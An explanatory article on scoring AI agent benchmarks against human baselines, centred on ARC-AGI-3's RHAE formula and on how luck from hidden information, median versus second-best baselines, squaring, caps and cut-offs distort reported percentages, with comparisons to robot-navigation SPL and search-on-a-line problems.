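# Luck and human baselines in AI agent benchmarks: when scores are fair and reproducible

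## What makes a comparison between an AI agent and a person valid and fair?

In an agentic benchmark, an AI system acts in an environment such as a game, a computer system or a simulated world, receives the result and acts again. After many such steps, it is scored on what it has achieved. Older AI benchmarks mostly consisted of questions with fixed answers, and grading meant comparing the system's answer with the correct one. Many agentic benchmarks report the score as a share of what people achieve on the same tasks. Chance or poor design can therefore distort a figure such as "80% of human performance" by affecting the agent's score, the human score, or both.

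### One task from start to finish

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to building agent tests, uses the example of an agent that has to book a flight. The environment is an airline's database with a few commands for searching and changing it. The agent receives the customer's request, which is its first observation. It issues a search command, which is an action, and gets back a list of flights. It picks one, enters the passenger's name and confirms, and a new reservation appears in the database. The agent then reports that it has booked the flight. The grading program ignores that report and checks whether the reservation exists.

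A run is one complete attempt at a single task or at the whole benchmark. A benchmark might contain a hundred booking tasks, and the agent's score would be the share that end with the right reservation.

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs software to connect it to the database. This software, called the harness, passes the model observations, carries out its actions, and determines what it remembers and which tools it has. In the booking task, the harness turns the model's written command into a real query and puts the reply into the model's next input. If the harness drops the early part of a long exchange to save space, the model may book the wrong day because the date is no longer in its input. Anthropic points out that any score for "an agent" is a score for the harness and the model working together.

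The human baseline is the human result against which testers compare an AI agent's result, so the agent's relative score depends on which people the testers choose. Suppose experienced travel agents complete 90 of 100 bookings and the AI agent completes 72. The AI agent then scores 80% of the baseline. If the testers had instead recruited first-time users who completed only 60, the same 72 bookings would be 120% of the baseline.

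### ARC-AGI-3 and what people read into it

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games that give the player no instructions, rules or stated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in AI reasoning, launched it on 25 March 2026. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours at each turn, sometimes with a short animation, and makes one move: one of up to five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge in later, harder levels. The score depends on how many levels the AI system completes and how many actions it needs, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed that human reference from the second-best player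 on each level to the median one, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

The choice of human reference matters because people read these scores as evidence of how close AI has come to human ability. ARC Prize invites that reading in its paper, which says the official leaderboard is meant to help the public sense how near frontier models are to human-level general intelligence. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The first figure is easy to misread, because the foundation had established only that each game was solved by at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it, which is far from showing that a typical person could solve them all.

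By September the gap had closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 62.7% with a harness (the software around the model) that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. With a harness that preserved the model's own reasoning between requests, the same setting scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This 36-point difference shows that a score means little without its harness. The headline of Constantin's news report, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), goes too far, since both scores came from the same model and no harness solves a puzzle alone. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had made claims about the model being artificial general intelligence (AGI). Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, disputed them, calling the ARC-AGI result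 impressive but no proof of AGI, and ARC Prize did not claim AGI either. In December Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported 100% for OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra, again with a harness suited to the provider's own system.

Nobody in that argument disputed the arithmetic. They disagreed about what the numbers were evidence for.

### Validity, reliability and fairness

A score is valid when it reflects the ability that its publishers say it measures. The joint standards of the American educational and psychological testing associations, quoted in Shepard (2016), attach validity to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. Astra's result, for example, can be good evidence that a system learns small, unfamiliar puzzle games in few moves but poor evidence that it could run an office. ARC Prize itself describes its games as tightly bounded and unlike the open-ended real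 world. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that claims of "human level" depend both on the benchmark and on which people the testers sampled.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench did not meet this condition, since an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of its airline tasks. Outcome validity means that a passing grade shows the agent actually succeeded. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified does not meet this condition, because a faulty repair can still pass the software tests.

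Reliability is the consistency of scores when testers repeat the procedure, according to the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which adds that no examinee is completely consistent. For an AI system, repeating the procedure can mean another sitting, a reworded prompt, different tools, a later date or a different seed, according to *Machine Psychometrics* (2026). A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so a tester can reuse it to produce the same layout or deal.

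Consistent scores can still be wrong. Many benchmarks use a language model to play the customer in a task like the flight booking. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. If everyone uses the same unrealistic customer, repeated scores may match closely and graders may never disagree, but the scores will not reflect how the agent treats real people.

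Benchmark builders have often left validity and fairness unexamined. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers, published up to 2024, that introduced language-model benchmarks. Of these papers, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 32.4% compared results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores.

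For a comparison to be fair, the person and the AI system should face equivalent conditions and counting rules. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls for the same task instructions, worked examples (if there are any), response format and access to outside tools. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes an attempt at this, in which people and models received the same opening prompt and list of available actions, and neither learned that the games belonged to an ARC test.

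A fair comparison also depends on how actions are counted. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, only inputs that affect the game count as actions, while reasoning steps and tool calls don't. A person's silent thinking isn't counted either, so the rule seems even-handed when a model only reasons between moves, but less so when it can also write and run programs. ARC Prize also tested Astra with that ability, but cautioned that the result reflected the model and its tools combined, since the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

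Unequal conditions can also hide ability. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, what a test taker does on the day, and competence, what it is capable of. A person who misreads a crowded screen and a model that stumbles over an unfamiliar answer format may both know how to solve the problem. Readers can seldom judge whether test conditions have hidden ability in this way. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that handle images and text, 49 of which had a human baseline. One of the 49 stated a time limit for its human participants, and one other stated the screen resolution.

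### Three ways for chance to enter

Two equally able test takers can get different results even under equal conditions. The most obvious cause is a random event in the environment. In a board game, for example, one player may roll a six while an equally good player rolls a one. Other environments shuffle cards or place obstacles at random. A tester can give every player the same rolls, shuffles and obstacles by fixing the random seed.

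Chance also enters through hidden information, or fog of war, which means facts about the environment that affect the result but that the test taker cannot see when choosing. Two guests in an unfamiliar restaurant look for the toilet. The corridor divides, and there is no sign. One guest turns left and arrives in ten steps, while the other turns right and walks forty. The building is deterministic, meaning that the same steps always lead to the same place, so only an uninformed guess separated their results. Fixing a seed would not remove this luck, because the layout was already the same for both guests. ARC-AGI-3 has this property in at least one level. Its games are deterministic, but ARC Prize still found what it called a "luck factor" in them.

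Finally, the test taker's performance may vary between attempts at the same task. A language model usually draws each next piece of text at random from a set of weighted options, so two runs can diverge in the first sentence and end differently. Turning off the random draw does not always remove this variation, because small rounding differences in parallel calculations can change which option is chosen when two are nearly tied. Anthropic notes that an agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. People's performance also varies, so a human baseline includes some of this variation too.

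### Noise and bias

The effect of all this on a score depends on whether the errors cancel. A measured result has three parts:

measured result = true value + bias + noise

Noise is the part of the error that differs from run to run and averages out over many runs. If the runs are independent, the noise in the average of n runs typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If single runs are typically off by 10 points, the average of four runs is off by about 5 and the average of a hundred by about 1. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark of cooperation between agents. Only 79% of its single test runs led to the same verdict under all three seeds, yet the models' overall scores correlated almost perfectly between seeds (at least 0.98).

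Bias is error that remains however often the testers repeat the measurement. Suppose an agent and the typical person both need 20 actions on average to finish a level, but the testers use the best of ten players, who needed 16, as their baseline. As a simple ratio, the agent scores 16/20, or 80% of "human" efficiency, even though it is as efficient as the typical person. A thousand more runs would measure the 80% more precisely, but only a different baseline would correct the bias.

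Random variation can also become a systematic bias. ARC Prize tested about ten people on each game, and chance determined whether they guessed well at a hidden fork. Every AI system is scored against the baseline published from their results, so a lucky group of players lowers every system's score on that level, in every run. Only testing more people would correct this. An agent's own luck can become a bias in the same way. If the toilet is on the right, a model that always turns left at the fork will take the long way round in each of a hundred runs, and its results will look perfectly consistent. Repeating the same layout can't average out that error, but testing the model on many different layouts can.

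## How is an agent's result turned into a percentage of a human's?

The simplest method, used earlier, is to divide the human's action count by the agent's, so an agent that takes 20 actions where a human takes 16 scores 80%. In ARC-AGI-3, that agent would get only 64% for the level, because ARC Prize squares the ratio. ARC Prize then applies a cap, a set of weights and two rounds of averaging to produce the final score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). Other rules could give the same play a very different percentage.

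### From action counts to RHAE

ARC Prize counts only actions, not time, computing power or data, and in *ARC-AGI-3* it calls this an "opinionated decision". It argues that counting actions exposes systems that try options blindly and allows a direct comparison between people and machines. Actions in failed attempts count too. A player may restart the current level at any time, but the restart is itself an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

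The score for one level is:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here h is the human baseline for the level and a is the agent's action count. The agent scores zero on any level it doesn't finish.

ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ so much in length. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If ARC Prize added up the actions for the whole game, five wasted moves on level 6 would outweigh anything that happened on level 1. Separate scores also show where in a game an agent starts to struggle.

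The level scores then go into a weighted average, with weight 1 for level 1, weight 2 for level 2, and so on. ARC Prize wants the first level to matter least because it is a tutorial that random play sometimes solves. *ARC-AGI-3* illustrates the weights with a five-level game, although the public games have six to ten levels. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the last level counts for 29% of the score and the first for 5%. In a ten-level game the last level counts for 18%.

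ARC Prize also limits the game score to the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completed the first k:

game score = the smaller of

- (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)
- (1 × score₁ + 2 × score₂ + … + n × scoreₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The total is the plain average over all games, so a short game counts as much as a long one.

An invented six-level game shows the arithmetic:

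| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | (h / a)² | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 45 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 5.75 |
| 6 | 60 | not finished | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 11.23, and 11.23/21 gives a game score of 53.5%. The agent completed levels worth 15 of the 21 points, so its limit was 71.4%, which did not affect this score. Had it earned the maximum on all five finished levels, its weighted average would have been 82%, and the limit would have cut that to 71.4%. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adopts the formula for its own puzzle benchmark and notes that speed on one level can make up for slowness on another, but never for an unsolved level.

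### What squaring does

An agent that finishes every level with 1.5 times the baseline actions scores 44%. It would score 67% if the ratio of baseline actions to agent actions were not squared, and 100% if the benchmark counted only completed levels.

ARC Prize squares the ratio because it found the unsquared version too generous. Without squaring, an agent that used twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit, which would make it hard to tell near-human play from wasteful play. Brute force was also a concern. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, the two best entries both explored as many actions as they could, hoping to find a winning combination. With squaring, an agent that takes ten times the baseline number of actions gets 1% of the credit instead of 10%.

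Critics have objected since the launch that this scoring method exaggerates the gap below human level. A reader who sees 1% will probably assume the agent can hardly play, but it may have solved the level in ten times as many moves as the human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned that machines and humans "aren't measured on the same scale".

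The critics have a point about which agents squaring penalizes most. If r is the ratio h/a, squaring lowers an agent's score by r − r², which is largest when r is one half. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human loses 25 points, while one that takes ten times as many loses only 9. Taking twice as many actions is hardly brute force, and a blind search would already score very little without squaring. ARC Prize's other reason for squaring is better. Squaring widens the score differences between agents that need less than twice the human count and narrows them between agents that need more. That is sensible for a test meant to show when AI reaches human level, provided nobody reads the result as a percentage of human efficiency.

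ARC Prize also added the square. The score is modeled on success weighted by path length, a robot navigation measure that divides the shortest possible route by the route the robot took and doesn't square the ratio.

Squaring can change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose one agent takes 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline on every level, while another matches the baseline on half the levels and takes four times as many actions on the rest. With equal weights, the first agent leads by 67% to 62.5% without squaring, but the second leads by 53% to 44% with it.

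The human count is also squared, so a change in the baseline changes the score by a larger percentage. ARC Prize republished 15 games in April 2026, and *Workspace Optimization* (2026) found that their baselines had risen by 11.3% in total. If a level's baseline rose by that much, an agent below the cap would earn 24% more credit for the same moves.

Critics also complain that RHAE combines two kinds of failure in one score. In a six-level game, an agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels but can't work out how the later ones function scores 6/21, or 29%. An agent that understands and finishes all six levels but takes 1.87 times the baseline number of actions also scores 29%. Readers need the level-by-level results to distinguish the two.

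### What the cap does

Without a cap, one lucky shortcut could dominate a game's average. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of an AI system that finds an exploit and finishes a level in two actions when the baseline is 20. The ratio is 10, and its square is 100, so that level would count as much as a hundred levels played at human pace.

The most a level can earn is almost certainly 1.15, although ARC Prize has published the cap in two versions. Its documentation squares the ratio h/a and then caps the result at 1.15, and the prose of its paper also gives 115% as the highest level score. The paper's equation, min(1.15, h/a)², caps the ratio before squaring it, which allows up to 1.15², or 1.3225. That equation probably has a misplaced bracket. Ning and colleagues apply the cap after squaring, as do *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait,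 2026) and *Workspace Optimization*. *VISTA* (2026) gives the same formula and used ARC Prize's official scorer, and *OPINE-World* (2026) describes it as the formula behind the official scorecards.

The bracket affects how many very fast levels an agent needs to make up for a slow one. With a maximum of 1.15, a very fast level earns a surplus of 0.15, while a level at twice the baseline loses 0.75. If all levels had equal weight, the agent would need five very fast levels to offset that loss. With a maximum of 1.3225, three would be more than enough.

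At launch the cap was 1.0, so fast levels earned nothing extra. ARC Prize raised it in April 2026 so that one poor level would no longer spoil an otherwise excellent game. The new cap still leaves little room for ordinary variation between levels. If a player needs half the baseline actions on half of a game's levels and double on the rest, with all levels weighted equally, the level scores are 1.15 and 0.25. These average 70%, even though the player is fast as often as slow, and by the same factor. A player can also match the baseline's total and still score below 100%. If the levels are equally long, a player who takes half the baseline actions on half of them and 1.5 times the baseline on the others uses exactly as many actions as the baseline but scores 80%. A score of 100% therefore takes much steadier play than most people's, and a player who is typical overall can fall well short of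 it.

Averages without a cap have misled people before. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, tested a program called DQN on 49 Atari video games. They converted its points in each game into a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

This scale sets random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%. In Video Pinball, random play earned 16,257 points, the tester 17,298 and DQN 42,684. The tester had beaten random play by only 1,041 points, so DQN's score came to 2,539%. If the tester had reached 30,000 points, DQN's 42,684 would have come to 192%. A weak human reference can also inflate the mean across games. An agent with DQN's Video Pinball result and 0% in 24 other games would still average 102%, or "better than human". Later researchers often reported the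 median game instead, because a few enormous scores don't affect it. But the median also hides total failure in just under half the games.

Ning and colleagues' results show that the squared action ratio would have the same problem. They tested 18 models on 17 unseen puzzle games, using the average action count of a few of their own team members as the human reference. On the first five levels of each game, Anthropic's Fable 5 came first with 36.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro came third with 29.8. When they removed the level cap and the completion limit, the same runs put Astra Pro first with 224.1 and Fable 5 fourth with 156.3. As a percentage of human performance, the uncapped score would make Astra Pro more than twice as good as a person, but it solved 23% of all levels.

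The cap hides most differences between results above human level. With a baseline of 20 actions, an agent that finishes in 18 gets the same 1.15 as one that finishes in five. More information is lost the more often an agent reaches the cap, and a strong agent reaches it most of the time. Banwait's agent, an open-weight model with a specialised harness, completed 143 of the 183 public levels in one run. It earned the maximum on 62% of the completed levels and matched or beat the human baseline on 66%, so only about 4% were at or above human level but still below the cap.

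Zeng and colleagues' agent, built around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, finished all 25 public games, each in fewer actions than the human baseline. It used 57% of the human total, yet its RHAE was 99.2%. An agent that exactly matched the baseline on every level would have used about 75% more actions and scored 100%. Zeng and colleagues' agent earned full marks on only 19 of the 25 games, because its many fast levels could not make up for the points lost on a few slow ones.

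ARC Prize considers the benchmark beaten when an AI system matches or exceeds human action efficiency on games it has never seen, so RHAE doesn't need to show by how much. For that purpose the cap is better than the alternative, as the Atari and *Witness* figures show. But the cap makes scores close to 100% nearly useless for ranking agents. *VISTA* reports total action counts alongside RHAE to separate runs with equal scores.

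### The cut-off at five times the human count

Testing a frontier model on the full set of games can cost tens of thousands of dollars. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. If the baseline is 20, the agent's game ends after 100 actions on that level.

ARC Prize calls the cut-off's effect on scores "negligible" because, with squaring, an agent that finished a level just after the cut-off would have earned less than 1/25, or 4%, of the credit for it. That is correct for the level where the agent stops. But a player must finish each level to reach the next, so the agent also loses any credit it could have earned on later levels, which carry the most weight.

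Suppose an agent matches the baseline on every level of a six-level game except level 2, where it needs six times as many actions to work out how the game works. Without a cut-off, it would score 91%. With the cut-off, it never reaches levels 3 to 6 and scores 1/21, or 5%. Almost all of the difference comes from those four levels, because the lost credit for level 2 is worth less than a third of a percentage point.

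This is an extreme case, and "negligible" was probably fair for the models that scored below 1% at launch, since few of them would have done well on later levels anyway. The cut-off matters more for an agent that learns slowly and then plays well. Zeng and colleagues tested one such agent, a version of theirs that kept its notes in prose instead of as a program. It took 1,219 actions to finish level 5 of the game CN04, compared with 279 for the full version. If the human baseline for that level is below 244 actions, ARC Prize's rule would have stopped the prose version there, and it would never have reached the sixth and last level, which carries 29% of the game's credit.

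Banwait's figures suggest how many points an agent can lose by getting stuck. His run scored 59.4%. Of the 40.6 missing points, he attributed 11.3 to extra actions on completed levels, 9.2 to the levels on which the agent got stuck and 20.1 to the levels it never reached. His agent had a budget of about 2,000 actions per game instead of ARC Prize's limit, so the figures don't measure the effect of the cut-off. A direct test would let the stopped agents play on and record how many finish the level and what they score afterwards.

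## How does hidden information let luck into the score?

The human action count in the RHAE formula can depend on luck. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest action count among ten first-time players. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that excluding the lowest count removes a freak result, while the second-lowest still represents strong human play.

Three weeks later, ARC Prize reported a problem with that choice. People had submitted nearly a million scorecards on the public games, and it had found a "luck factor" in at least one level of one game. Players could not tell at the start which route was best, and an early choice could prevent them from reaching the lowest action count however well they played afterwards. ARC Prize did not name the game or the level.

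Since the games are deterministic, this luck must come from hidden information. *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points to the last level of the public game ls20, where fog covers all but the player's immediate surroundings. This may or may not be the level ARC Prize meant.

ARC Prize responded by switching to a median baseline and raising the level cap from 100% to 115%. It said the two changes together raised the scores of both people and AI systems by about half a percentage point.

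### A level with a hidden exit

In a hypothetical level, the player stands in a corridor with the exit ten moves away, either to the left or to the right, and nothing on the screen shows which. A player who guesses correctly finishes in 10 actions. One who guesses wrong takes 30: ten to a dead end, ten back and ten more to the exit. Even a perfect reasoner can only guess, so it takes 10 actions half the time and 30 the other half.

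Now suppose ten people play the level, each with an even chance of guessing right. The second-best count is 10 as long as at least two of them do. Their guesses can fall in 1,024 equally likely patterns, and only 11 of those contain fewer than two right guesses:

P(second-best = 10) = 1 − 11/1,024 = 98.9%

Against a baseline of 10, the perfect reasoner scores 100% after a right guess and (10/30)², or 11%, after a wrong one. The average is 56%, and more reasoning would not raise it. The ten players also guessed, and they understood the level no better than the reasoner did. The launch rule then selected one who had guessed right.

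That selection happened separately on every level. If a six-level game had a fork like this on each level, one player would have a 1 in 64 chance of guessing right every time. Yet there would be a 94% chance that the baseline was 10 on all six levels, because the second-best count on each level could come from a different person.

The half-point effect that ARC Prize reported is a poor measure of how much such luck matters, because it combines two changes and averages over all levels. If one wrong guess cuts the score for the last level of a six-level game from 100% to 11%, the game's score falls by 25 points, but the average over the 55 games on which ARC Prize tests frontier models falls by less than half a point.

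### When a median helps

ARC Prize now uses the upper median, which is the middle count or, with an even number of players, the worse of the two middle ones. With four or five players that is third place, and with ten it is sixth. In the corridor, sixth place is 10 only if at least six of the ten players guess right:

P(upper median = 10) = (210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 37.7%

Otherwise it is 30. The perfect reasoner's score now depends on which of the two baselines the panel happened to produce:

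| Baseline | Probability | Score after a right guess | Score after a wrong guess | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.7% | 100% | 11% | 56% |
| 30 | 62.3% | 115% | 100% | 107.5% |

Over all possible panels, the reasoner would average 88%, which is closer to the truth than 56%. But a benchmark has only one panel, so the same agent could score 56% on this level against one group of people and 107.5% against another, equally able group.

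Testing more people usually shrinks this kind of error, but here it hardly would. With 100 players, the upper median still has a 46% chance of being 10. The results form two clusters of about the same size, and the median falls on the border between them, so a few guesses can move it from one cluster to the other. More players do make the average more stable. Ten players usually average within about three actions of 20, and a hundred players within about one. But a single player who wanders around for 500 actions would raise the average of a ten-person panel from about 20 to 68.

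The median works much better when good luck is rare. Suppose only one opening choice in five leads to a shortcut. The second-best of ten players finds it by luck 62% of the time, while the upper median reflects it only 0.6% of the time. ARC Prize says its median "reduces the impact of luck on any individual level", which is true in a case like this. The median is also stable when the counts form a single cluster, say from 18 to 25, because moving one place up or down the ranking then changes the baseline very little.

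When good luck is common, the median gives a stable baseline, but unlucky test takers score low. If four players in five guess right, the upper median of ten players' action counts is the lucky count 97% of the time, and the one test taker in five who guesses wrong scores 11%. Plotting the action counts for each level would show which of these situations applies. Anyone can do this for ARC Prize's 25 public games, using the 342 step-by-step human replays it has published.

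### What the best possible player could achieve

In the corridor, a baseline of 10 requires knowledge that no first-time player has. It is the hindsight optimum, the best possible result for someone who already knows everything hidden. The same-information optimum is the best possible average result for someone who knows only what the test taker knows. Here it is 20, the average of 10 and 30. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an agent's shortfall against both kinds of optimum, using one ideal player that knows which world it is in and another that knows only how likely each world is.

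With the two optima, a tester can separate poor play from missing information. Suppose an agent averages 24 actions in the corridor because it sometimes dithers:

24 − 10 = (24 − 20) + (20 − 10)

Better play could save the first 4 actions. The other 10 are what *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls "irreducible regret". If two levels look the same to the player but require different moves, no single way of playing can be best in both. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) adds that hidden facts do no harm by themselves. Missing information wastes actions only when it changes which move is best. If the corridor had an exit at both ends, the player would still not know what lay beyond the edge of the screen, but either choice would take ten moves.

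Some benchmarks publish hindsight figures. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an "optimal playthrough" for its games, an estimate of the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the rules and the goal, although the official score doesn't use it. Ning and colleagues store the optimal number of steps for every level of their puzzle benchmark and report efficiency against it alongside the human-based score. No panel's luck can change such a figure, but first-time players should not expect to reach 100%. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) illustrates this with a game about finding a coin in unfamiliar rooms. Its upper bound is a search program that has the full map, and it adds a second program that has to discover the rooms as it goes.

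The same-information optimum is harder to calculate, because the designer needs to know how likely every hidden fact is and what the player could infer from each observation. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a close approximation is possible. An AI agent manages an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, while six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and the health of a supplier, affect the importer's costs. A reference program receives the same weekly reports as the agent. It calculates the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short list. An agent scores 1 if it matches the program's average cost, and 0 if it does no better than a simple reordering rule that ignores the warning signs.

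The four models that Deb and Krishnan tested detected between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, yet their average scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. Two of them would have saved money by following the simple rule. A reference program with access to the hidden conditions could not have shown this so clearly, because its lead would have combined the effect of information the agents lacked with the effect of their poor use of the information they had. The comparison still slightly favours the reference, because it has the exact probabilities and the models got only a description in words.

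An agent scored above 1 in 33 of 196 scored runs. These scores are valid because the reference program aims for the lowest average cost, and an agent that makes a riskier bet will sometimes win it. In the corridor, for example, a player can finish in 10 actions when the same-information optimum is 20. Beating the reference in one run is therefore weak evidence of better play, but a higher average over many runs is strong evidence.

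### Average first, then divide

Testers can compare people and an agent fairly without calculating either optimum. They can make many versions of the level, half with the exit on the left and half with it on the right, and average the action counts before taking the ratio. The perfect reasoner then averages 20 actions, and so do people who can only guess. The reasoner's score is (20/20)², or 100%, as it should be for a player who does exactly as well as people do.

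Scoring each layout separately and then averaging gives a different answer. Against the same human average of 20, the squared ratio is (20/10)² = 4 after a right guess and (20/30)² = 0.44 after a wrong one, for an average of 222%. ARC Prize's cap would reduce the 4 to 1.15 and the average to 80%. The uncapped figure is too high because the squared ratio rises steeply when the agent's count is low, so a lucky run gains far more than an unlucky run loses. The cap removes most of that gain but none of the loss, so the capped figure is too low.

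Varying the layout also cancels out the effect of habits, such as always turning left at a fork. But designers have to build and check the extra versions, and testers have to spread them over more people, because a person can play a game for the first time only once. Where that is impractical, testers may be able to estimate the luck in each run and subtract it, as poker researchers do.

### Robots in unfamiliar buildings and a cow at a fence

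Researchers in robot navigation faced the same problem years earlier. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL, the measure on which ARC Prize modeled RHAE:

SPL = average of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

S is 1 if the robot reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't, ℓ is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route the robot took. A robot that always arrives but travels twice the shortest distance scores 0.5. The shortest route is a hindsight optimum, because finding it requires a map and many of these tests take place in buildings the robot has never seen. In the corridor, a perfect reasoner would have an SPL of 0.67.

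Anderson and colleagues called SPL "rather stringent", wrote that 0.5 would be a good result in a complex, unfamiliar building, and suggested measuring people's SPL to find a realistic score. RHAE goes further and replaces the shortest route with the action count of a human who also didn't have the map. The launch rule partly undid this improvement, because the second-best of ten people in the corridor matches the shortest route 98.9% of the time.

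*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) describes how SPL works when a robot has to find any object of a given kind, such as a chair. SPL compares the robot's route with the shortest path to the nearest chair, so a robot that starts near one chair but goes to another farther away gets a low score, even if it had no way of seeing the first. The robot can look around without lowering its score, because turning on the spot adds nothing to the length of its route. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a move made just to see what happens counts as an action.

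Batra and colleagues also warn that short routes leave much less room for detours than long ones. Similarly, a bad guess at a hidden fork lowers the score more on a short level. An extra 20 actions reduce the level score to 11% if the baseline is 10 actions, but only to 69% if it is 100.

The competitive ratio measures how far a searcher falls short of one who already knows where the target is. *Online Search With a Hint* (2020) defines it as the distance the searcher travels divided by the distance to the target, in the worst case. If the searcher knows how far away the target is but not on which side, the best guaranteed ratio is 3, according to *Towards a General Framework for Searching on a Line* (2014). The corridor has this ratio, since the worst case takes 30 actions and the direct route takes 10.

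If the distance is unknown too, the ratio rises to 9. The usual illustration is a cow looking for a hole in a long fence, a problem that *Online Competitive Searching for Rays in the Half-plane* (2025) traces to work by Beck in 1964. The cow's best plan is to walk one step in one direction and come back, then two steps in the other direction and come back, then four, eight and so on. The worst that can happen is that it turns round just before the hole. Suppose the hole is a hair's breadth beyond the point where the cow turned after eight steps. The cow goes back, walks 16 steps the other way, returns and only then finds it:

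2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) + 8 = 70 steps

That is 8.75 times the direct distance, and the ratio approaches 9 as the distances grow. No fixed plan can guarantee a ratio below 9. A searcher that makes some of its choices at random can lower the expected ratio to about 4.59, according to *A Nearly Tight Lower Bound for the d-Dimensional Cow-Path Problem* (2022). In the corridor, choosing the first direction by coin toss lowers the ratio from 3 to 2, but no strategy can lower it to 1.

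If a lucky player had set the baseline by walking straight to the hole, a cow with the best possible plan could need nine times as many steps. The formula alone would give it (1/9)², or 1.2%, but ARC Prize's cut-off at five times the human count would stop it before it arrived, so it would score zero. These are worst cases, and a 64-by-64 grid limits how far away an exit can be. Still, an agent can play excellently and get a very low score against a hindsight baseline.

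### Why automated checks miss a lucky choice

Before the launch, ARC Prize did check for a different kind of luck, winning a level through random play. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, programs pressed keys at random for up to a million steps to confirm that this couldn't happen except on the easy opening levels. Another program mapped the situations a player can reach in a level and estimated how often random play would win, with a limit of once in 10,000 attempts.

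The corridor level could pass those checks easily. Suppose a player has to press the right one of four keys ten times in a row to reach the exit. Random play would succeed about once in a million attempts. A player who understands the game will press the right keys but still has to guess the direction, with an even chance of being wrong. The random tests measure how often a player can succeed without understanding the game, so they don't measure the luck factor, which affects people and AI systems that already understand the game.

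Mapping the level doesn't reveal the problem either. Each point on the map combines the picture on the screen with the hidden state of the game, so the program can find the ten-move route without showing that a player couldn't recognise it. To find such forks, a designer would have to look for places where the screen and everything the player has seen so far fit two layouts, then check whether the best next move differs between them. The size of the detour after a wrong choice would show how much luck can affect the score.

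### Is coping with uncertainty part of the skill?

One could object that the benchmark is supposed to test how agents handle hidden information. Real tasks rarely come with full information, and a capable agent should know how to act without it. ARC Prize took this view in the announcement that disclosed the luck factor. It wrote that imperfect information "isn't inherently a problem" and becomes one only when the baseline is so tight that a single unlucky early choice dominates the score.

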